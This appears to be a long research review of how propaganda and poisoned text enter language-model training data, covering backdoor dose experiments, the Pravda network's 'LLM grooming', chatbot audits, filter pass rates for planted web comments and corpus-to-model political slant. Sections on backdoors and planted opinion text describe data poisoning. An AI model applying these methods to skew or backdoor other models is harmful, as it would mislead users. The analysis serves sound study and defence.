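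$$f_{\text{threshold}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Larger models have already learned the most useful things about the web, so they have room for rarer facts. Gu and colleagues inferred from how loss fell with model size that the rarity of the facts a model can learn grows as its size to the power of 1.28. When they trained models on biographies of varying frequency, they found an exponent of 1.15, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Larger released models in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families could similarly answer questions on less popular subjects. For these models, the researchers had to use visits to Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often each fact appeared in the training text.

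This seems to conflict with the finding that 250 documents are enough whatever their share of the training data. One difference is that a backdoor is a single rule, which takes up very little of the model's capacity and helps it predict every poisoned document. The biographies used with the smaller model contained 1.6 million separate facts, each useful in only a few places. A model can therefore learn a backdoor from a share of the data that would be too small for it to learn a birth date.

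Comparing models of different sizes also makes the two results easier to reconcile. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, *M*, the number of times a fact has to appear is the threshold frequency multiplied by a quantity proportional to *M*, which falls only as 1/*M*<sup>*α*</sup>. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, that number would shrink by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, while the corpus grows more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues' larger models did need somewhat fewer poisoned documents than their smallest. The agreement could be a coincidence, since one experiment concerns facts and the other a backdoor, but it shows that a minimum share of the training text can amount to a nearly constant number of documents.

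A minor propaganda site might fall below the threshold for a small model, which would then learn nothing from it, consistent with the averaging argument. A large model is more likely to learn the site's claims, so the assumption that small sources don't matter becomes weaker as models grow. The threshold also applies to text that contradicts propaganda. If a state agency repeats its account of a protest in hundreds of articles and one local newspaper reports something different, a model may learn only the agency's account and give answers that are more one-sided than the corpus.

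None of these experiments measured the threshold for a political stance. A slant that runs through every article in a newspaper may be easier to learn than a list of facts, because the same pattern helps predict all the articles. But general patterns can also have thresholds. Gu and colleagues found one when they trained small models to calculate the slope of a line, using new numbers each time. They also point out that real text mixes easy and difficult material, so the overall effect of adding a source may look gradual even if each claim in it has its own threshold.

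### Repetition and deduplication

If a model learns a claim only when it appears often enough, a source teaches the model more by repeating a few claims than by making many. Gu and colleagues showed this by discarding some of their biographies and repeating the rest more often. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

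Short statements had an even larger effect. The team further trained another model on real Wikipedia biographies, then added compressed versions that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. When the short versions had 10% as many tokens as the originals, the model performed four times as well on the biographies. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many facts. A slogan or a standard phrase that appears in every article might have the same advantage over a long argument, though this experiment tested only biographical facts.

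Deduplication reduces repetition, but mainly when the wording is the same. Suppose 400 websites carry identical copies of a state agency's article about a protest, and independent journalists have written 20 other articles about it. Before deduplication, the agency's version makes up 95% of the text on the protest. Afterwards, it is one of 21 articles, and its share is under 5%. In this case, the averaging argument is largely right about curation.

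Suppose that 100 of those websites had rewritten the article in their own words. If the filters for near-copies miss these versions, the agency's account still makes up more than 80% of the text. A model can still learn what the versions have in common. Gu and colleagues chose new sentence templates and shuffled the facts each time a biography came up, and their models learned the facts once they appeared often enough. Churina and colleagues likewise spread each false answer across texts in the style of news, forums, encyclopaedias and social media.

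Developers may also put some repetition back, as the Olmo team did with its highest-scoring pages. If the corpus included the agency's one surviving article seven times and the 20 independent ones once each, the agency's share would rise from under 5% to 26%. So how deduplication affects a slant depends on whether a campaign copies or rewrites its text, and on which pages the quality filter scores highly.

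### Doses and outcomes compared

The amounts below aren't directly comparable, because a given share of the text used in further training isn't equivalent to the same share of a full pretraining corpus.

| Study and stage | Text added | Dose | Outcome | Rival text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Backdoor that produces gibberish | 250 documents; 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model | Worked at all four sizes; 100 documents failed | None |
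| Alber and colleagues, pretraining | False claims about vaccines | 2,000 articles; 0.001% of tokens | Harmful content up 4.8%; benchmarks unchanged | Yes, including medical research |
| Gu and colleagues, pretraining | 1.28 million invented biographies, 410-million-parameter model | 30% or 40% of tokens | Near-zero accuracy at 30%; about 80% at 40% | None about the same people, but web text competed for space |
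| Churina and colleagues, further training | False answers on 52 known facts | 10%, 50%, or at least 90% of texts | False answer preferred on 5–9%, 27–33%, or over 55% of questions | Yes, except when all texts were false; also in earlier pretraining |
| Tian and Rizoiu, further training | False capital cities | 1,000 statements per country | False capital preferred in 95.8–100% of direct tests; picked 1.7–14.4 points more often in a game | Only from earlier pretraining |
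| Tian and Rizoiu, further training | Misleading bushfire posts | 100 passages; 1.76% of tokens | Arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against 1 of 36 with neutral text | Probably only from earlier pretraining |

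## Whether propaganda on the web reaches training data

In the experiments on dose, researchers put the text into the training data themselves. Propaganda on the open web can be lost at several points before it reaches a model. A crawler has to find the page, and the archived copy has to contain the article, not just an empty frame. The page then has to pass the language and quality filters. If the article also appears on other sites, deduplication may keep a different copy. The developer has to include the page in the final mix, and its claims have to appear often enough in training for the model to learn them.

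A page with a 50% chance of passing each of these six steps would have a 1.6% chance of passing them all. The real odds vary from site to site, and passing one step is weak evidence of passing the next. Much of the public debate about Russian propaganda in chatbots has ignored these steps, or has treated pages that a chatbot found through web search as if the model had trained on them.

### The Pravda network

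The debate began with the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. Its operators copy all their posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels, and machine-translate many of them. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages.

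An older figure of 3.6 million articles a year is quoted more often but rests on less evidence. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, an American nonprofit. Its researchers counted the articles published on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours in early 2025, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. More than half of the articles in the sample came from the Serbian-language site. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. Later accounts often mistake the 3.6 million estimate for a count of articles published in 2024, although CheckFirst's total suggests that it was about the right size.

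The same report introduced the term "LLM grooming" for placing text online so that language models will absorb it and repeat its point of view. The American Sunlight Project inferred this aim mainly from how badly the sites serve human readers, arguing that articles hardly anyone reads are probably meant for machines. The sites had no search function, their scrolling often failed, and their translations contained obvious errors. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer.

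That guess is reasonable, but an operation can also lack readers because it is cheap and badly run. The report suggests two other possible motives: saturating the internet with pro-Russian material, and making claims more believable by having people see them in several places. It also dates the network's appearance to February 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but one of its footnotes gives early 2022, before the release.

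Better evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots comes from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's internal documents. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays the investigation, they include a plan for about 200,000 German web pages meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The plan is evidence only of intent, and contractors have reasons to promise results to their clients.

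The American Sunlight Project had little evidence about whether the text had reached any model. Its press release spoke of the "likelihood" that the articles were flooding training data. In a footnote to the report, the group concedes that outsiders don't know whether developers remove duplicates. This is a serious gap because the network publishes almost nothing but copies.

### What the 33% figure measures

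A week later, a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, seemed to supply the missing proof. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes how NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, analysts wrote one neutral question, one question that assumed the claim was true, and one prompt meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, rebutted it in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in 18.22%.

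The 33% figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Two-thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, and NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the neutral ones. An answer also counted as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

NewsGuard's result is even weaker evidence about training. NewsGuard accused the network of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests web search, but also described how propaganda could saturate training data. Other organisations then reported the result as a finding about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* made the same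 claim.

NewsGuard's examples suggest that chatbots found the propaganda by searching the web. One chatbot answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump by citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. Pretraining a model takes much longer than two weeks (the Olmo team needed 56 days of computing), so the chatbot must have found the article through search. In all, 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

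The remaining answers are harder to interpret. The percentages imply that 151 answers repeated a false claim. Not all of the 56 answers that linked to the network were among them, so more than 95 repeated a claim without linking to it. In those cases, the chatbot may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, used a Pravda page without citing it, or accepted what the prompt assumed. Because the network copies everything it publishes, the claims were also available from their original sources.

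In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, down from 52% in March. Both figures include answers that neither repeated nor rebutted the claim. The two tests may have used different claims, but changes in search and in the developers' instructions would explain such a large drop in three months more easily than new pretraining would.

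### Gaps in credible coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered data voids as another explanation for the links. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. If a user asks about a claim that no newspaper has checked, a chatbot with a search engine may find only the sites that made it up.

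On 22 April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. In each city, they asked every chatbot each question four times, which gave 416 answers in total. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that it was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda site as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

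The links followed the type of question closely.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test (5) | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories (5) | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 |

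Differences in wording partly explain the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots explained his reasons. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and they also counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim.

Their explanation fits the links well but the false answers less well, since 17 of the 21 false answers didn't cite a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and gave few false answers. The study therefore can't show that Pravda pages led Gemini to confirm false claims. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models made up their false answers, although several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same questions.

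The study also can't settle whether grooming works through training. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda on all kinds of questions, whereas data voids would produce them only on obscure ones. But a subject with few reliable pages on the web also has few in a corpus crawled from the web. The mixture formula implies that propaganda in training data should have its largest effect on those subjects. Either grooming through training or data voids would therefore produce the pattern in the table.

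Every question in the study ended with a request for sources and specific links, which encourages a chatbot to search. All the chatbots had access to web search, and nobody compared their answers with and without it. The NewsGuard test had the same limitation. The two studies got different results for how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, and neither isolates what the models learned from their training text.

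Chatbots can also find propaganda through web search and cite it, which is a separate problem from training on it. Euronews was still reporting such citations in July 2026, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. A developer can deal with a bad search result by blocking the site.

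### What Common Crawl contains

DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, searched the Common Crawl web archive for the network's pages. By November 2025, the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the network's main English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the way the site presents its pages to crawlers. This is good evidence that the text has passed the first step toward training data, which is inclusion in a web archive.

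Each crawl collects about two billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one crawl. The true share of any single crawl is probably lower, because the 40,000 seems to be a running total over several crawls. But that count leaves out the network's sites in other languages, which would raise the share.

The network's share of the pages on a topic could be far larger or still tiny, depending on the topic. Suppose all 40,000 of its pages are about the war in Ukraine and the crawl has four million pages on the war. The network's share is then 1%. If its pages have a stance of 1 and the rest average −0.5, the formula for skew gives 0.015, too little for any questionnaire to detect. Now suppose the crawl has 50 pages on alleged weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 40 are from the network. Its share is then 80% and, with the same stances, the skew is 1.2 out of a maximum of 2. This result holds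 only if the pages survive curation and 40 of them are enough for a model to learn from, and few people will ask about the laboratories.

DFRLab then tested whether a finished model had learned propaganda from the archive. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The researchers typed in the opening of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original words. The results differed from one operation to another:

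| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because the model's data ends in December 2023 |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Recited almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing recovered |
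| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | Nothing recovered from the articles |

The Glassbridge pages failed at the second step because they load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty frames. Paid press releases on the same sites loaded normally, so the difference came from how the pages loaded rather than what they argued. Llama could reproduce one of these releases, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War.

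The Russian results are harder to interpret. DFRLab concludes from Reliable Russian News that a site can be in Common Crawl without being in a model's training data. That is true, and Meta's filters may well have removed the site. But Llama could also have trained on each of the site's pages once and learned something from them without being able to recite any. Models recite text best when they have trained on it many times, and the RT article had at least 17 copies. The RT result also doesn't show that the text came through Common Crawl, since other sites could have copied the article.

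Reciting an RT article also doesn't show that Llama's other answers are skewed. DFRLab didn't ask Llama about biological laboratories without including the first line of an RT article in the prompt.

The audit included no test of whether the Pravda network affected any model, and nearly all the network's pages in Common Crawl date from after Llama's training data ends. DFRLab nevertheless writes that the concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is much too confident, because the 40,000 pages are in a raw archive and nobody has shown how many of them survive any developer's filters. DFRLab's own 10,000 unrecovered pages are another reason for doubt. DFRLab also relies on the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which doesn't carry over to subjects with plenty of competing text, such as most of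 Russian foreign policy. A defensible claim would be that the pages could skew some models on obscure subjects if those models' developers filter lightly.

Deduplication could help or hurt the network. Since its articles are copies, a developer who removes duplicates may discard the Pravda version of an RT report and keep RT's own. The corpus would then contain the propaganda, but the network would have added nothing. A machine translation isn't an exact copy, though, so it may not be removed, and in a language with few web pages it may be the only article on its subject.

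A claim can also reach a corpus through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network. Developers value Wikipedia and often add it separately, so a sentence based on a Pravda article could get into the training data even if the developer had blocked every Pravda site. The citation would have little effect, however, unless the sentence it supports repeated the network's version of events.

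The next test is to search a finished, filtered corpus for the Pravda network's pages, since the published evidence on the network covers only the raw archive. Researchers have run this kind of search for Chinese state news and found it in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus.

### How much text gets through the filters

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the intermediate steps for another kind of text, the comments that readers leave on public web pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each stage:

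$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured, injectable})$$

"Injectable" means that an outsider can add text to the page, and "captured" means that this text remains after software converts the page to plain text. Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections. They then replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the Olmo team's published filters.

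| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter for its topic | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The last three curation filters together let through only 5.5% of the pages that reached them. About 39 in 1,000 comments posted on pages that accept them would enter the corpus. A filter that removes only whole duplicate documents made no difference, because each comment was on a different page.

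But the filters weren't removing propaganda in particular. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues didn't find significant. The filters judge a page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. A one-sided comment may therefore get through if it appears under a well-written article, while a page full of symbols is removed even if its comments are fair. The language filter accounts for much of the overall loss, but it doesn't check English text for slant. If the other rates are the same for English pages, nearly 10% of comments on them would survive.

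Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo team's corpus. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. It also assumes someone has added text to every page with a comment section. Some sites would block such comments in ways a saved copy doesn't reveal, and other developers' filters could be stricter or weaker.

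The 0.13% figure doesn't apply to the Pravda network, whose operators control whole pages. Their articles don't depend on a comment section, but they also have no better article above them to raise the page's quality score. Clumsy translations and broken layouts might lower their scores, whereas a polished article on RT would probably score well. Nobody has published quality-filter scores for either. Whether filtering changes the balance between political sides is a separate question.

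Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed unnatural text, such as the strings used to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinion survived in recognisable form. A rewriter is supposed to preserve what a page says, so plausible opinions are harder to remove this way than unnatural text.

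### From the corpus to the model's answers

Graf and colleagues also tested whether a model learns from such text once it is in the corpus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, adding short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then used new questions to measure how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. The results below are for the largest model, with the added text written as a chat between a user and an assistant.

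| Added text, share of training tokens | Base model (%) | After fine-tuning as an assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001% | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01% | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1% | 71.5 | 54.0 |

One token in 100,000 was enough to shift the base model by 11 points on companies that are widely discussed elsewhere on the web. This resembles a political stance more than a backdoor does, because the model came to prefer one side of an open question without any trigger phrase.

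However, the dose was less natural than it looks, because the added text for each pair of companies consisted of only 40 questions and answers. If each was about 50 tokens long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each one about 260 times at the lowest dose and 26,000 times at the highest. Real campaigns also repeat text, but a developer who removes repeated passages as well as duplicate pages would remove much of this repetition.

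Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect in the largest model and a smaller part of it in the smallest. When the added text had no labels marking questions and answers, which makes it more like ordinary web writing, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning, even at the highest dose. The two or three points that remained in the table could be chance, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Routine fine-tuning thus removed most of a mild preference between two companies in a small model, whereas DFRLab writes that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only remedy is to train the model again from the beginning.

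## Linking a model's political stance to its training documents

Graf and colleagues knew which text they had added to their corpora, so they could measure its effect directly. The origin of the left-of-centre opinions that audits find in many chatbots is unknown, and looking for it among billions of documents is much harder. Some researchers compare the slant of a corpus with the slant of the model trained on it. Others change the corpus and see whether the model changes. A third group starts from a model's output and estimates which documents made it more likely.

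### Comparing corpora with models

Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They chose three open models whose corpora don't overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). Classifying every document would have taken too much computing, so they drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the others. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as documents that weren't in English.

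Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one of the two labels was neutral, the other label applied. If one was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label applied. "Neutral" covered documents with no political content as well as political ones without a clear lean.

| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
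|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

About one document in 20 leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. As a check, the team counted articles from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. These counts support the direction of the imbalance, but 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning, and the team looked only at documents that the classifiers had already labeled left- or right-leaning.

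Curation may reduce the political imbalance, since the two corpora with the highest ratios, RefinedWeb and the Pile, are also the ones that Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four. The corpus for Olmo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, had 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so a single developer's choices may change the balance considerably. But the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, and none is politically balanced.

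The classifiers' errors matter more than their overall accuracy suggests. In a test on 2,923 news articles labelled by people, the classifiers correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the corpora may lean further left than the table shows. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. The error rate must be much lower on recipes and product pages, but because about 95% of each corpus is neutral, mislabelling just 2% of the neutral documents would produce more than a third of all the documents counted as political. A second test, on documents from a training corpus, couldn't reveal this kind of error because it included no neutral documents.

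To compare the corpora with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed a stance on each of eight policy issues. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether a document supported or opposed each policy, and scored the corpus as

$$S=\frac{\text{supporting}-\text{opposing}}{\text{supporting}+\text{opposing}}$$

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, which gives a score of −0.09. The team then correlated the eight scores with the model's stances on the same issues, measured with the voting-advice statements described earlier.

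The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, three of which involve post-training data. The four pretraining pairs in the table average 0.84. Pythia's result wasn't significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the number of invalid answers it gave.

Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with its corpus is limited evidence that a model's opinions follow its training data. Each model and corpus are compared on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. Support counts as left-wing for four of the policies, such as social welfare, and as right-wing for the other four, such as budget cuts. If a corpus and a model both lean left, they will both tend to favour welfare and oppose budget cuts, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Based on the published counts for RefinedWeb,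 a hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight issues would have a correlation of 0.91 with the corpus, higher than Falcon 2's.

The result shows that the models lean the same way as their corpora, but it barely tests whether more slanted text on an issue goes with more slanted answers. Ceron and colleagues cite law and order as a sign of this closer match, because both the corpora and the models slant only weakly on it. But in RefinedWeb and the Pile, the counts on migration are even closer to balance than those on law and order, and Falcon 2 still opposes restrictions on migration.

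The corpora are also so similar that we can't tell from these correlations which one shaped which model. Across the eight issues, any two of the four correlate at 0.93 or more, averaging 0.96, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Since Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, their correlation with the Pile, which Falcon 2 didn't train on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, studied 32 United States Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, for which a survey had asked Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. They asked each of eight models every question 30 times. They also searched five corpora for keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document they found supported the ruling, on a scale from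 1 to 5. Its ratings of 80 documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

Two of the models were early versions of Olmo, which were trained on Dolma, one of the five corpora. Their answers correlated with Dolma's slant at 0.57 and 0.63. Even with the higher correlation, the slant accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases. Some of the rest may be measurement error, since the samples could be small. For example, the keywords for a case about lethal injection matched 206 documents in Dolma.

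Xu and colleagues conclude that models reflect their training data more than public opinion. For most models they found no significant correlation with the survey answers, which is evidence against chatbots simply mirroring the public. But six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed, correlated significantly with the same three corpora. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with the nearest public equivalent of its corpus and at 0.48 with the answers of Democrats, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. As in Ceron and colleagues' study, the results would look much the same if web corpora and chatbots merely shared a general lean.

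Audits of political content in web corpora also give conflicting results. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a filtered collection of pages from Common Crawl. It found a clear left lean on subjects such as gender equality and abortion rights but rough balance on economic ones. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of RefinedWeb, documents against free-market policies outnumbered those in favour by almost three to one. Both corpora consist of scraped web pages, so this difference may come more from how the documents were labelled than from the text itself.

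A model's opinion of a newspaper may well come from its training text, but evidently not simply from how often two phrases occur together. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among news stories about 3,855 events. The models tended to favour left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between stories changed which stories they chose. How often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in the training data didn't explain these preferences, and some outlets with low counts ranked highly.

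### Further training on partisan text

Changing a model's training text can show whether that text affects its political stance. In an early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models: GPT-2, which continues text, and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks. They used six sets of text of about the same size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit, with non-political forums as the centre. They chose established media sources to test text that wasn't openly hateful or toxic, and removed anything a classifier flagged as hateful to avoid creating hateful models. They then placed each model on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10.

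Training on left-wing text generally moved the models left, and training on right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift the paper highlights came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's score on the social axis from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most shifts were far smaller. RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic axis after training on Reddit, and by 0.64 and 0.61 after training on news.

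In the paraphrase test described earlier, rewording the instruction alone moved GPT-3.5 further than these averages. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues questioned RoBERTa differently, by comparing the probabilities it gave words such as "agree" and "disagree" when filling in a blank. Still, the consistent direction of the shifts is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

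The small shifts are some evidence that a model's existing lean is hard to move. Feng and colleagues also tried larger amounts of partisan text and more passes over it, and neither moved RoBERTa to the extremes of the chart. They found this reassuring, but it also follows from the mixture formula, because a model that matches its training text takes on that text's average stance. Few people on a partisan forum would score 10 or −10 on every question, so copying them more faithfully won't produce such a score.

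Another test split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, models trained on later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text, as one would expect if American writing had become more polarised. Among the exceptions to the usual direction, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on later right-wing Reddit posts than after training on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that it had picked up the anti-establishment mood of those forums. If so, a model can learn the particular views in a body of text, which the label "right-wing" describes poorly.

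The slant also affected tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. The team fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on identical examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. On misinformation, the original model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true items and on false items) of 88.8%, compared with 88.6% for the version trained on left-wing news and 86.0% for the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts.

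The models' errors favored different groups, which these averages don't show. After further pretraining on left-wing Reddit text, RoBERTa scored 89.8% on hate speech against Black people and 85.1% on hate speech against white people. After right-wing Reddit text, the figures were 88.0% and 86.9%. Models with a left-wing slant were also more likely to flag misinformation from right-wing outlets and less likely to flag it from left-wing ones, while models with a right-wing slant did the reverse. The gaps are small, but every version was fine-tuned on the same data, so the slant from further pretraining had survived fine-tuning and changed which mistakes the model made.

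Feng and colleagues then combined the predictions of the differently slanted models, which raised accuracy in detecting misinformation to 90.9%, higher than any single model's. Opposing slants can offset one another when separately trained models' predictions are combined. Ordinary pretraining puts all the sources into one model, so there are no separate predictions to combine.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are now old models, and they were trained on the partisan text last, which gave it an advantage over earlier training data. Researchers have since used the same experimental design on larger models with Chinese state news.

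### Removing a source and training again

Training a model from scratch without a source shows what that source contributes alongside the others. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) sorted the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, each with a different kind left out. They tested the models on question answering and on toxic language, such as insults and threats. The study didn't measure political stance, but its results show why removing a source can be a misleading test of its influence.

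Academic papers made up 13% of the corpus. Removing them raised the model's score on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing the pages from Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so much academic material that the papers weren't needed. Medical research was harder to replace, and removing it cut the score on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

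Propaganda that many sites copy may resemble the academic papers. Even if removing a state news agency's website from the training data doesn't change the model's answers, the agency could still be shaping them through the hundreds of other sites that carry its articles. To measure the agency's influence, a researcher would also have to remove the copies and rewritten versions.

The results on toxic language are more relevant to political stance, because they concern how a model writes by default. Removing books, about 7% of the corpus, lowered the score for toxic writing by 6.2%. Removing Wikipedia, about 2%, raised it by 4.2%. One source can therefore offset the effect of others, much as neutral reporting might offset a partisan slant. However, each removal was tested with only one model, so part of these differences could be chance, and each removal also made the corpus smaller.

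Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, which discard the web pages that a classifier scores lowest. Filtering made the models more likely to write toxic text, even though they did better on most other tasks. The team had already found that the classifier didn't generally give toxic documents low scores, and that books scored high on both toxicity and quality. Filtering for good writing can therefore change a model's tone in ways nobody intended.

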